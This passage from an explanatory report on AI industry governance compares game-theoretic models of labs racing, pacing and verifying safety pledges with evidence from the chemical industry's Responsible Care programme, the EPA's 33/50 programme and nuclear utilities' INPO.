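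In Polborn's model, a firm that sets stricter limits than its rivals is less likely to win and doesn't reduce the probability of catastrophe, because the least careful firm determines that probability. In Gan's model, each laboratory adds to the hazard, so one that almost stops its research removes nearly a third of it. The value of a single company's pledge therefore depends on whether the danger comes from every company or only from the least careful one.

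### When a commitment makes rivals slow down

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful than Gan about the effect of one firm's commitment. In their model, if a firm can convince its competitors that it will spend more on safety and move more slowly, they slow down too, and all the firms can end up better off. The researchers find that such commitments improve welfare in some environments but not all. According to UChicago Harris, a government-backed project that put safety before speed could have a similar effect on private competitors.

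Gan's results are consistent with this, since they also show rivals slowing down if one laboratory holds back a great deal. But with two rivals at 35 per cent and a remaining risk of 57 per cent, their slowdown is far too small to replace a common rule.

Rivals might also be waiting already. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that a first-mover advantage can lead firms to release an AI system too early, but that they may instead delay to learn from their competitors' experiments. If firms are already delaying, one that pledges to wait may give up little, and its pledge takes away experiments that the others were hoping to learn from.

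The laboratories in Gan's model also choose their research shares once and keep them, so they cannot agree to slow down on condition that the others do. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026) and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), firms can react to one another over time, so it matters how soon each can tell that a rival has stopped.

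## Can rival laboratories hold each other to a pledge?

Real laboratories, unlike those in Gan's model, can respond to what their rivals do. They could sign an agreement that penalizes anyone who breaks it, or each could hold back as long as it sees the others holding back.

### A race between careful and careless teams

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, model two teams racing to dominate some field with AI. The race has W steps. In each round a team plays SAFE, which means following safety precautions, or UNSAFE, which means ignoring them. A safe team pays a cost c and completes one step. An unsafe team pays nothing and completes s steps, where s is greater than 1. The teams also divide a market benefit b in proportion to their speeds. With b = 4, c = 1 and s = 1.5, a team earns the following in each round:

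| | Rival is SAFE | Rival is UNSAFE |
|---|---|---|
| **Team is SAFE** | b/2 − c = 1 | b/(s + 1) − c = 0.6 |
| **Team is UNSAFE** | sb/(s + 1) = 2.4 | b/2 = 2 |

During the race, a team earns more by choosing UNSAFE whatever its rival does, and two unsafe teams earn more than two safe ones. The first team to finish wins a prize B, which the teams share if they finish together. The reason to be careful is that, at the end, a team that has ignored safety throughout has a probability p_r of a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned.

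In a short race, the prize is much larger than the market benefit. Suppose there are 100 steps and the prize is 10,000. Han and colleagues measure success by average earnings per round. Two safe teams take 100 rounds and win half the prize each, or 50 a round. Two unsafe teams take only 67 rounds, so half the prize is worth 75 a round, but each keeps it only with probability 1 − p_r. Leaving out the market benefit, two teams earn more by being safe when

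B/(2W) > (1 − p_r) × sB/(2W).

This simplifies to p_r > 1 − 1/s, which is one third when s is 1.5.

Teams may still be careless when the risk of disaster is above a third. At a risk of 60 per cent, two safe teams earn 51 a round each and two unsafe teams earn 31. But an unsafe team that races a safe one takes the whole prize and averages 61, while its rival gets 0.6. Many teams meet in pairs and copy the strategies that have earned the most, so carelessness tends to spread unless the risk is above 1 − 1/(3s), or 78 per cent. Between a third and 78 per cent, the teams therefore face a dilemma, because they end up careless even though they would all earn more if all were careful. With more than two teams, the dilemma covers a wider range of risks, because a single careless team can take the prize from all the others.

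"Better" here means better for the teams. The model leaves out harm to the public, who might well want precautions even where skipping them is better for the teams. The threshold of one third also depends on counting earnings per round, which makes a prize worth 50 per cent more if it arrives in two thirds of the time. Measured by total earnings over the race, teams would do better with precautions once the disaster risk passed about 0.7 per cent.

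### Why copying a rival's last move is not enough

A team could start safe and then do whatever its rival did in the previous round. This strategy often sustains cooperation in repeated games, but Han and colleagues find that it does not help in a short race. An unsafe rival gains half a step in the first round, keeps that lead to the end and wins the prize. In a long race, where the market benefit matters more than the prize, one bad round does little harm and the strategy works.

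The length of the race also determines whether occasional inspections deter anyone. If a team loses one round's earnings when an inspector catches it, it has a good reason to be careful in a long race, but in a short race the loss is trivial next to the prize.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants based their choices partly on their opponent's previous behaviour, and that those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option.

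### Punishing everyone, or only those who promised

Teams can also slow down an unsafe rival, for instance by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to collaborate with it. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) adds a strategy in which a team always acts safely and punishes a rival that acted unsafely in the previous round, though punishing also slows the team that does it.

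Suppose a punishment slows the rival by 1 step a round, from 1.5 to 0.5, and the punisher by 0.3, from 1 to 0.7. The punisher finishes after about 142 rounds and takes the prize, while the rival would have needed 198. Careful teams then prevail even if the risk of disaster is so low that all the teams would have earned more by taking it. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation. If punishing slows the punisher by a full step a round, the punisher makes no further progress and the rival still wins, but later. Careless teams then remain common in much of the dilemma range.

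Rewarding careful teams by helping them go faster avoids over-regulation, because careless teams still prevail when the risk is low. But rewards usually reduce carelessness in the dilemma range less than punishments do, and a careful team does better if it accepts help without giving any.

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race in which teams choose whether to expose themselves to punishment. Before the race, each team can promise to be safe, and the commitment takes effect only if both promise. If a team then breaks the commitment by playing UNSAFE, its rival or an outside body can slow it down. A team that refuses to promise can be unsafe without penalty, and a team that was willing to commit also plays UNSAFE if its rival refuses.

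The table applies this to the earlier example and leaves out the small cost of making a commitment. The punishment slows the cheat by 1 step a round and stops the punisher altogether.

| Disaster risk | Both keep a commitment | Either refuses, so both are unsafe | One breaks its promise, unpunished | One breaks its promise, punished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 51 | 62 | 122 | 44 |
| 40% | 51 | 46 | 91 | 33 |
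| 60% | 51 | 31 | 61 | 22 |

The last two columns give the earnings of the team that breaks its promise. Teams earn more by refusing to commit when the risk is 20 per cent, and nobody punishes them for refusing, but they earn more by committing when the risk is 40 or 60 per cent. A refuser cannot take advantage of a team willing to commit, because that team is careful only if its partner has made the same promise.

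Han and colleagues find that commitments work better in two situations than punishing all risk-taking. Commitments avoid over-regulation when the risk is low and punishment is effective and does the punisher little harm. They also usually lead to less unsafe behaviour when the risk is in the lower part of the dilemma range, particularly if punishment greatly harms the punisher. At risks of 75 per cent or more, the two systems differ little, because both make teams careful. The results are similar if an outside body does the punishing, though a smaller penalty reduces carelessness less.

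### Do the promises bind, and would anyone see a breach?

Without a penalty, a team gains by breaking its promise at all three levels of risk in the table. Han and colleagues suggest that teams could use legal contracts to enforce their commitments. They contrast this with the Windfall Clause, a proposal for AI companies to share extraordinary profits with society, which would need new legal infrastructure. But a contract between real laboratories would have to specify which tests to run and what to do if an AI system failed them, because a court cannot easily enforce a promise to develop AI responsibly. The model leaves out this difficulty by treating SAFE as a single, well-defined action.

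Even if the contract is clear, the injured team may not want to enforce it. In the example, a team that punishes a cheat loses about 1 a round, while a team that ignores the breach earns 0.6. Each team would rather leave the punishing to others, which is another form of free-riding. An outside body with its own budget would avoid this problem.

The model also assumes that a team sees what its rival did in every round. Suppose instead that the rival discovers a breach either immediately or never. At a disaster risk of 60 per cent, the punishment in the table deters cheating if the chance of discovery is at least about 25 per cent. At a risk of 40 per cent, the chance of discovery has to be at least about 70 per cent, because a team that cheats is more likely to keep what it wins. Good monitoring therefore matters most when a disaster is serious enough to justify an agreement but not likely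 enough to deter members from breaking it.

It is also unclear how well the model's account of learning applies to AI. Teams in the model learn whether to take risks by copying those that did well in earlier races. Laboratories in a single race to build AGI would have to judge the danger beforehand, and if they underestimated it, they might all refuse to commit. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) objects more generally that existing models focus on winner-takes-all races. Companies that share safety benchmarks or test one another's models may have less reason to race.

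### Holding back without a contract

Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (September 2026) examines whether firms could slow down without a contract or fine. In its model, two firms each choose their speed of development at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), and see each other's capability immediately. A safety threshold represents the level of capability that safety research and institutions can cope with. It rises at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1.

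A disaster can happen only when the more capable firm is above the threshold. Both firms then face the same hazard, which may grow with how far that firm is above the threshold, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Each unit of capability that a firm adds raises its own profit at rate α and lowers its rival's at rate β. Because α is greater than β, both firms gain when they advance together. They discount future profits at a rate r greater than α − β.

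Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour. In the racing profile, both firms always go at full speed. In the pacing profile, a firm that is behind goes at full speed until it catches up. The firm ahead chooses when to stop and wait for its rival or for the safety threshold, though it may never stop if safety is far behind. Once the firms are level, they race up to the threshold and then move with it at speed g. If they are slightly above the threshold, they pause until it reaches them, and if they are far above it, they race.

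### When pacing pays, and when it lasts

Suppose the hazard is a constant λ whenever the leading firm is above the threshold, and both firms start exactly on it. If both pace, their profits grow at g(α − β) and there is no danger. Each firm's future profits are then worth 1/(r − g(α − β)) times its current annual profit. If both race, profits grow at α − β, but the hazard reduces their value in the same way as a higher discount rate, so they are worth 1/(r + λ − (α − β)). Joint pacing is worth at least as much as joint racing when

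r − g(α − β) ≤ r + λ − (α − β),

which simplifies to λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

This comparison shows which outcome the firms would prefer if they could choose together. Because each chooses alone, two cutoffs determine which profiles are equilibria. The pacing profile is an equilibrium when the hazard is at least (1 − g)(α − β), the same cutoff as in the comparison. Below it, a firm would abandon pacing, because it can always race forever and earn at least what it would in a joint race. The racing profile is an equilibrium when the hazard is at most (1 − g)α, the higher cutoff.

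Suppose that full-speed work raises a firm's own profit at a rate of 20 per cent a year and lowers its rival's at a rate of 10 per cent a year. Suppose also that firms discount the future at 15 per cent a year and that the safety threshold rises at half speed. The cutoffs are then 5 and 10 per cent a year. Payoffs are measured in years of current profit.

| Hazard above the threshold | Both pace | Both race | Which profiles are equilibria |
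|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 10 | 14.3 | Racing only |
| 7.5% a year | 10 | 8 | Racing and pacing |
| 15% a year | 10 | 5 | Pacing only |

A leader that slows to half speed on its own loses 10 percentage points of profit growth a year, so it slows down only to escape a hazard above 10 per cent. If both firms slow down, each loses only 5 points because its rival's progress does it less damage, so slowing down together is worthwhile at any hazard above 5 per cent.

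When the hazard is 7.5 per cent, both firms would prefer to pace, but a firm that expects its rival to race will race too. A public pledge could help even without a penalty, because each firm only needs to be confident that the other will pace. At 2 per cent, firms would need some reward or penalty to keep a pledge.

If the hazard rises with distance above the threshold, the same cutoffs apply to an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth as much to the firms as it is under the rising one. When the hazard is constant, faster safety progress lowers both cutoffs. If the threshold rose at 80 per cent of full speed instead of 50, the cutoffs would be 2 and 4 per cent.

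A hazard too low to make firms pace may still be unacceptable to the public. At 2 per cent a year, ten years of racing carry an 18 per cent chance of disaster. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms counted some of society's losses as their own. The cutoffs rise with the profits from faster development. If capability affected profits ten times as strongly, the hazard would have to reach 50 per cent a year before both firms preferred to pace. In the model, pacing may therefore be hardest to sustain in a booming industry, where firms would forgo the most profit by doing so.

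Firms can also leave it too late to agree to a pause. With a hazard of 7.5 per cent, two equally advanced firms will pause if they are no more than about one year of full-speed work above the threshold, which means waiting up to about two years. If they are further above it, they do better to keep racing and accept the danger.

The pacing profile partly avoids Barrett's objection that nobody believes a threat to end cooperation forever, because if one firm pulls ahead, the other catches up and the two can then go back to pacing. Fudenberg and Koh also examine a harsher strategy, in which both firms race forever after any departure. Neither firm could gain by abandoning that punishment alone, but in the middle range both would gain by abandoning it together, so Barrett's objection still applies.

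These results are more hopeful than Gan's, mainly because the firms can see and respond to each other's moves, and there is no separate prize for finishing first. But the model has only two firms, and it treats a lagging firm's full-speed development as harmless because the hazard depends only on the leader. If firms that are behind cut corners, as participants did in the race experiment, letting them catch up would create a danger that the model omits.

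### Progress that rivals cannot see

A laboratory may use more capable models internally than the ones it sells. To study this, Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm deploys a new capability after a fixed lag, and that until then the capability is invisible to the rival and produces no profit or danger.

Cheating is more attractive when it takes time to detect, because the rival keeps to the slower, safe pace while the cheat builds a lead. If the safe pace is half of full speed, a firm that races in secret for a year gains a lead worth half a year of full-speed work. The rival then starts to race too, but the gap never closes because both firms are moving at full speed. The cheat keeps the extra profit until a disaster happens.

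In the example, with a hazard of 7.5 per cent, pacing can survive a lag of up to about six years. The limit falls to about one year at 5.5 per cent and to less than three months at 5.1 per cent. Small lags therefore matter only when the firms have little to gain from pacing. Above the upper cutoff of 10 per cent, pacing can survive any lag, and below the lower cutoff of 5 per cent, it cannot survive even a short one. The limits on the lag would be shorter if secret models brought in profits before release, for example by speeding up the firm's own research. Secret models could also be dangerous before release, which the analysis does not allow for.

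Firms that want to pace their development therefore have a reason to reveal their progress before deployment, for instance by letting an outside evaluator work inside the company.

### What verification can and cannot do

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the research organization RAND, shows that the value of verification depends on how dangerous racing is. It models two countries, but rival companies could face the same choice. Each country develops AGI at a baseline pace or accelerates, which means putting less effort into reducing risk. The country that develops AGI first receives A and the other receives B. If only one accelerates, the cautious country still comes first with probability x, below one half. If either accelerates, both lose C because of the greater danger.

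Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is one quarter. A country's expected payoffs are then:

| | Rival stays at baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Country stays at baseline** | 60 | 40 − C |
| **Country accelerates** | 80 − C | 60 − C |

A country that accelerates against a cautious rival raises its expected prize by (0.5 − x)(A − B), or 20. If C is below 20, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and each country accelerates whatever the other does. If C is above 20, it is a coordination game, in which each country will stay at baseline if it expects the other to do the same.

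If C is 30, a country should stay at baseline when it thinks its rival is at least two-thirds likely to do the same, and inspections could provide that confidence. If C is 10, inspections alone would not keep a country at baseline, because even when it knows its rival will stay there, it earns 70 by accelerating and 60 by staying at baseline.

Even then, inspections can help if the countries choose again in every round until one develops AGI, and each responds to acceleration by accelerating permanently. Leaving aside what the countries earn from lesser AI systems along the way, one that accelerates secretly gains 20 if AGI arrives before its rival notices, but loses 10 in any case. It therefore cheats only if AGI is more than 50 per cent likely to arrive before its rival notices. To deter cheating, the rival must notice within six rounds if the chance of AGI is 10 per cent in each round,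 or within three if it is 20 per cent.

So verification has to get faster as AGI gets closer. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which studies a pause between two leading AI powers, likewise finds that countries need more monitoring when they have less time to respond to a secret advance. Because monitoring is expensive, they may be unable to sustain the agreement even before the country that is behind catches up. Cheaper monitoring or a faster response would make the agreement last longer.

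### What laboratories would have to observe

To enforce a pledge with penalties, laboratories need to know who has made it and whether each member is taking the precautions it promised. They do not need to know how capable a rival's models are. Membership can be checked against a public list of signatories. Checking precautions requires evidence from inside the company that is good enough to convince a court or whoever imposes the penalty, and early enough to affect the race.

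For pacing to work without a contract, each laboratory has to know how capable its rival's best models are, including unreleased ones, but it doesn't need to know which precautions the rival takes. Both also have to agree on where the safety threshold is. In Fudenberg and Koh's model everyone can see the threshold, but real laboratories may disagree about how much capability their safety methods can handle. A company that sincerely puts the threshold higher than its rival does would look to that rival as if it were racing.

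Proposals for monitoring governments' commitments suggest what monitoring a pledge between laboratories might involve. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that slowing AI development requires largely the same infrastructure as halting it, including the ability to monitor how developers use AI chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) discusses inspectors working for an international authority under an agreement that would let companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep serving existing models but not research frontier capabilities. The inspectors would therefore need to know how many chips a company was using and what its chips and staff were working on. A government can require a company to admit inspectors, but under a pledge between rivals, each laboratory would have to admit them voluntarily.

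Detailed reports on capabilities could also backfire, because learning that a rival is close can lead a laboratory to take more risks. An inspector could reduce that danger by reporting only whether each laboratory had kept to the agreed pace. This would be enough for laboratories that start at the same level, but one that starts behind would also need to know when it had caught up.

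## Did the chemical industry's voluntary programme reduce pollution?

For more than a decade, the American chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had no outside inspectors and expelled nobody, so its record shows what an industry pledge achieves without enforcement. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), trace the programme to a loss of public confidence. Favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent between 1980 and 1990. Polls also found that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one chemical company from another, so the Bhopal disaster hurt every company's reputation. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) describe such a disaster as the "stick" for firms that want a better image.

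The Chemical Manufacturers Association, which later became the American Chemistry Council, adopted Responsible Care in 1989 and required all its members to take part. By the late 1990s it had about 180 members, which produced most of the industry's output.

### Codes without inspectors

Responsible Care had six codes containing more than 100 management practices, which covered pollution, plant safety, workers' health, distribution, the handling of products by customers, and emergency planning with neighbours. The codes specified the procedures a firm should have but not the results it should achieve. The pollution code, for example, called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without setting an amount. A firm could respond with a change as large as redesigning a production process or as small as using less paper in its offices.

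Each firm assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. The association's policy was to expel firms that persistently ignored the codes, but it had not expelled any by the time King and Lenox wrote. One board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The lack of expulsions was partly due to antitrust law, which limits the penalties competitors can impose on one another. The board also consisted of executives from the firms it would have had to punish.

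The association relied on embarrassment instead, holding thousands of meetings a year where careful firms could identify and pressure careless ones. Some scholars thought this pressure, together with shared values and practical advice, could change firms' behaviour without penalties. Others expected firms to join for the good publicity and do little.

### Members compared with non-members

King and Lenox analysed the toxic emissions that 3,606 American chemical plants, belonging to about 1,500 firms, reported to the EPA for 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, based on how much of each a firm can spill before the law requires emergency action. A pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect from a plant of its size in the same line of business.

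Firms were more likely to belong to the programme if they were large, specialized in chemicals or had names that business students recognized. These firms had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation, so they had a reason to join even if others did not. Firms that polluted more than others in their line of business were also more likely to belong, perhaps because they had more to gain from advice and from membership's protection against lawsuits and regulators.

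From 1990 to 1996, members improved more slowly than non-members, relative to other firms in their line of business. Members still became cleaner, and the whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the ten years. But after the programme began, the annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points at non-members and only about 2 points at members. When King and Lenox compared individual plants instead of firms, the increases were about 13 points for non-members and 6 points for members.

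In these comparisons, membership, size and the other factors explained less than 7 per cent of the variation in relative improvement across firms and years. An accident or new equipment can greatly change a plant's emissions in a single year.

### Why a simple comparison misleads

Members and non-members may differ for reasons unrelated to the programme. Suppose firms with old plants cut pollution by 5 per cent a year and firms with new plants by 10 per cent, whether or not they join. The programme has no effect, but it seems to slow improvement by 5 percentage points a year if only the firms with old plants join, and to speed it up by the same amount if only those with new plants do. Economists call this problem self-selection because firms choose whether to join.

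Responsible Care attracted dirtier firms, but we cannot tell from this alone whether comparing members with non-members overstates or understates the programme's effect. A dirty firm may depend on a process that is expensive to change, or it may still be able to make cheap improvements that cleaner firms made years ago.

King and Lenox partly addressed this problem by comparing each firm with its own record at other times, which removes any difference between firms that stays constant. The estimated effect of membership was still negative but no longer statistically significant, meaning chance could easily explain it. This estimate relies only on firms that joined or left during the period, and few did. Membership grew from 130 chemical producers in 1990 to 160 in 1996. King and Lenox therefore concluded that the programme had probably not helped, but were cautious about saying it had done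 harm.

### Did joining increase pollution?

In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) followed 3,278 plants belonging to 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001. To deal with self-selection, they used instrumental variables, which are factors that affect whether a firm joins but don't otherwise affect the plant's pollution.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger illustrate the idea in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an earlier version of their study. If local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care becomes cheaper for Dow because it has already done some of the work. When Dow joins, all its plants become members, including one in Louisiana that faced no such pressure. If plants like the one in Louisiana become cleaner than similar plants outside the programme, membership is a likely cause.

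For firms with several plants, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used the characteristics of each firm's other plants in this way. This does not work for a firm with only one plant, so for the full sample they used two other factors: whether the firm had belonged to the association before Responsible Care existed, and how common membership was in its part of the industry.

They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution per employee, which they used because they lacked output figures, rose by 15.1 per cent. Pollution across all the plants in the sample fell by about 4 per cent a year, so members' emissions did not necessarily rise from year to year, but an increase of 15.9 per cent cancels between three and four years of that decline.

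Membership could have this effect if it protects a firm from criticism and lawsuits. With less to fear from activists and regulators, the firm may put less effort into cutting pollution.

The size of the increase is uncertain, however. The earlier version of the study covered 2,735 plants and measured air pollution per employee. It mainly estimated increases of about 3 and 5 per cent, with a plausible range from a 2 per cent reduction to a 12 per cent increase. Without instrumental variables, the estimate was about 20 per cent, so most of that apparent increase came from differences between the firms that joined and those that did not.

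The raw averages in the earlier version point in the opposite direction, with air pollution per employee falling by 11.8 per cent a year at members and 2.6 per cent at non-members between 1990 and 2000. But a few very dirty plants can dominate an average, and members started with more pollution to cut. The estimates adjust for a plant's past pollution, size, industry and location.

The instruments depend on assumptions that nobody can fully test. If Dow's engineers learn something in New Jersey that helps them clean up the plant in Louisiana, that plant will improve for a reason unrelated to membership. Firms that belonged to the association before 1989 may also have differed from other firms in ways that still affected their pollution years later. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger ran statistical checks and found no sign of a problem, but such checks can detect only some faulty instruments.

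They also argue that King and Lenox had poor data on output. King and Lenox estimated the size of plants in earlier years partly from the production ratios that firms reported to the EPA. A plant whose output fell by a fifth should report a ratio of 0.8, but some might report 8 or 80. Errors like these make a real effect, good or bad, harder to detect.

The two research teams agree that membership did not reduce pollution but disagree about whether it increased pollution. The evidence for an increase depends heavily on the sample and the method. The codes also covered more than pollution, and there is some evidence that membership reduced accidents at chemical plants in the same years.

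### What outside certification changed

Responsible Care introduced a voluntary review by other firms in 1996, but the reviewers did not check a company's emissions or whether it obeyed the law. In 2002 the association announced a redesign that included mandatory certification by independent auditors. Certification started in 2005, and every member had to complete its audits by the end of 2007.

*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) examined whether third-party certification reduced emissions, using data on 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. It compared the change in members' emissions after certification began with the change at non-members over the same years, and found no discernible effect on average.

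This method, which economists call difference-in-differences, assumes that members' and non-members' emissions would have followed similar paths if certification had never begun. The two groups need not have been equally clean at the start. The result can depend on whether researchers measure cuts in tonnes or as percentages. If members cut their average emissions from 200 tonnes to 160 and non-members cut theirs from 100 to 80, members cut twice as many tonnes, but both groups cut their emissions by a fifth.

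The same difficulty appeared in a preliminary draft, Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado's *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2013). In a simple comparison of averages, the emissions gap between members and non-members narrowed by about 58,000 pounds per plant after certification, which was unlikely to be chance. But in percentage terms, members' emissions fell no faster than non-members'. More detailed estimates showed some sign of a benefit in 2009 and 2010, but those years followed the financial crisis, so changes in output may have affected the two groups differently.

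The finding is compatible with the estimate that early membership raised pollution by 15.9 per cent. Vidovic and colleagues measured what certification added for existing members, whereas Gamper-Rabindran and Finger measured the effect of membership before certification existed. If membership did raise pollution at first, the later study suggests that certification did not reverse the increase.

One reason may be that the auditors certified a firm's management system, not its emissions. A firm had to show that it set environmental goals and checked its progress, but it chose those goals itself. Certification may also have confirmed much of what the law already required, since government rules covered 75 per cent of the activities in the programme's original codes by 2002, up from 13 per cent in 1988.

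Yet the chemical association modelled its certification on ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. Two studies that Vidovic and colleagues consider the most systematic found that plants certified under ISO 14001 cut their emissions more than other plants did, so auditing management systems may help in some circumstances. Firms that choose certification could respond to it differently from firms that must accept it to stay in their trade association.

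Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, compared 1,136 plants over the same period and found that certification had no significant effect on the probability or severity of accidents either. This does not rule out an earlier benefit from membership itself.

The American Chemistry Council's own figures are more favourable. Its *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that nearly 1,200 facilities undergo outside audits and that hazardous air pollutants have fallen by 6 per cent since 2017. But the council compares members only with their own past, so the figures don't measure the programme's effect.

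### A government programme with numerical targets

The EPA's 33/50 programme was a voluntary scheme from the same period, but it had a measurable goal. It asked companies to help cut national releases and transfers of 17 toxic chemicals by 33 per cent by 1992 and by 50 per cent by 1995, as EPA's *The 33/50 Program* explains. In 1988, the baseline year, more than 6,000 companies had reported 1.4 billion pounds of these chemicals. The EPA first invited the 600 companies with the largest amounts, and 236 of them made commitments, according to an early agency press release. In its final report, the EPA (1999) said the programme had exceeded its goals.

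Meeting the national target did not show that the programme had caused the reductions. GAO's *Toxic Substances*, a 1994 report by the audit office of the US Congress, found that releases and transfers had fallen by 40 per cent. But companies outside the programme had made 26 per cent of the reductions, and 40 per cent of the reductions had taken place before the programme began.

These two groups of cuts may overlap, because non-participants probably made some of the early cuts. Participants' cuts after the programme began therefore made up between 34 and 60 per cent of the total reduction. That equals between 14 and 24 per cent of the 1988 amount, compared with 40 per cent for the total reduction. Participants might have made some of their cuts without the programme.

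Researchers disagree about how much the 33/50 programme reduced emissions. Innes and Sam (2008) note that Khanna and Damon found significant reductions due to the programme in 1999, but that Vidovic and Khanna argued in 2007 that the effect disappears after allowing for the general decline in emissions at the time. Innes and Sam's own research and some later work support Khanna and Damon's finding.

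Other American programmes have a similarly mixed record. Nicole Darnall and Stephen Sides compared more than 30,000 firms and found that non-participants performed 7.7 per cent better than participants, according to *Study* (2008) in the trade magazine *Environmental Protection*. As with Responsible Care, this could be because the programmes weakened firms' efforts or because they attracted firms with worse prospects.

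### When outsiders change too

The reductions outside 33/50 could be evidence against the programme or partly a result of it. If participants found a cheap way to replace a toxic solvent, their suppliers and competitors could copy it without joining. Lyon and Maxwell (2007) argue in *Public Voluntary Programs Reconsidered* that spreading such information is one of the main things a government programme can do. They warn that once the information has spread, there may be no detectable difference between participants and non-participants, even if the programme succeeded. Zhou, Bi and Segerson (2020) show in *Evaluating Voluntary Environmental Programs with Spillover Effects* that standard methods give inaccurate estimates when a programme also affects non-participants.

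An invented example shows how large the error can be. Members and outsiders start with equal emissions, and each group would cut them by 10 per cent without a programme.

| What the programme does | Members cut | Outsiders cut | Members' apparent advantage | Whole industry cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 10% | 0 points | 10% |
| Helps members only | 20% | 10% | 10 points | 15% |
| Helps outsiders half as much as members | 20% | 15% | 5 points | 17.5% |
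| Helps outsiders as much as members | 20% | 20% | 0 points | 20% |
| Helps outsiders more than members | 12% | 20% | −8 points | 16% |
| Moves members' dirty work to outsiders | 20% | 0% | 20 points | 10% |

The programme reduces pollution most when outsiders learn everything that members learn, but comparing the two groups then shows no effect. Members appear to have the largest advantage in the last row, where pollution has only moved from members to outsiders. This shift, called leakage, makes a programme look better than it is.

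King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have helped outsiders more than members, perhaps by drawing the attention of activists and regulators to firms that had not joined. The codes also called for members to audit their suppliers and customers and train them where necessary. Either the outside attention or the audits and training could explain why non-members began to improve faster after 1990.

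Spillovers alone could explain why members did no better than outsiders, but they could explain why members did worse only if the programme helped outsiders more than its own members. Alternatively, new laws or public pressure may have sped up improvement everywhere, while membership protected firms from some of that pressure. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used instruments to correct for which firms joined, but they still compared members with outsiders, so their results cannot show which explanation is right. A better test would be to check whether outsiders that traded with members improved faster than other outsiders.

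### Free-riding or shirking?

Firms could free-ride on Responsible Care. Only 130 of about 1,500 chemical firms belonged in 1990, although they owned roughly a third of the plants. The rest paid nothing towards the programme, yet Barnett and King found that their shares were as well protected from other firms' accidents as members' shares were.

These outsiders, however, polluted less than members on average, allowing for size and line of business, and their improvement sped up more after 1990 than members' did. They were free-riding on the industry's efforts to improve its reputation, but there is little sign that they left members to do the work of reducing pollution.

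The evidence of shirking is stronger but indirect. Dirtier firms were more likely to join, membership did not speed up their improvement, and the association expelled nobody. In the earlier version of Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's study, membership led to a statistically significant reduction in pollution per employee at only about 1 per cent of participating plants. They looked for the pattern that Dawson and Segerson's model predicts, in which some members cut pollution while others free-ride, but did not find it among either large or small plants. The effect was more favourable at plants that were initially dirtier, possibly because they faced more pressure from other members or had more to learn.

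Emissions data cannot show whether a firm carried out the practices it had promised. A member could have followed every procedure in the codes without cutting pollution any faster, because the codes set no target. The fault would then lie in the standard rather than the firm's compliance, and inspectors checking the same procedures would have found nothing wrong. The disappointing results after 2005 fit this explanation, but they would also fit audits that failed to catch shirking.

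Recruiting more firms would not have solved either problem. If membership raised pollution by 15.9 per cent and would have had the same effect on non-members, bringing them in during the 1990s would have increased the industry's pollution.

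## Why have some industries' voluntary schemes held better than others?

Most chemical firms did not join Responsible Care, which had no independent inspectors for more than a decade. American nuclear utilities, sellers of synthetic DNA and buyers of Bangladeshi clothing set up different kinds of schemes, which can be compared on the share of the industry that joined, who checked compliance, the consequences of a breach, and what firms that stayed out gained.

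### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. Nuclear utilities responded by creating the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit body that inspects its members. By the end of 1980 every American utility running or building a nuclear plant had joined, according to *Learning by Accident?* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996).

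Nuclear plant operators joined their industry's safety body because another accident at any plant could have ruined them all, much as Bhopal later hurt every chemical company. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* reports that the US commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill gave the same explanation when it considered a similar body for offshore drilling.

INPO describes its methods in a chapter of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*. The organization has 22 members and a budget of about $110 million a year, mostly from their dues. A team visits each plant roughly every two years. Full reviews, which alternate with smaller visits, bring in 18 to 25 experts, some of them on loan from other utilities. They watch control-room crews handle simulated emergencies and compare the plant with standards that often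 go beyond the law. INPO scores the plant from 1 to 5 and reports the results to the utility's chief executive. Between visits, its staff follow the plant's data and supervise weak plants more closely.

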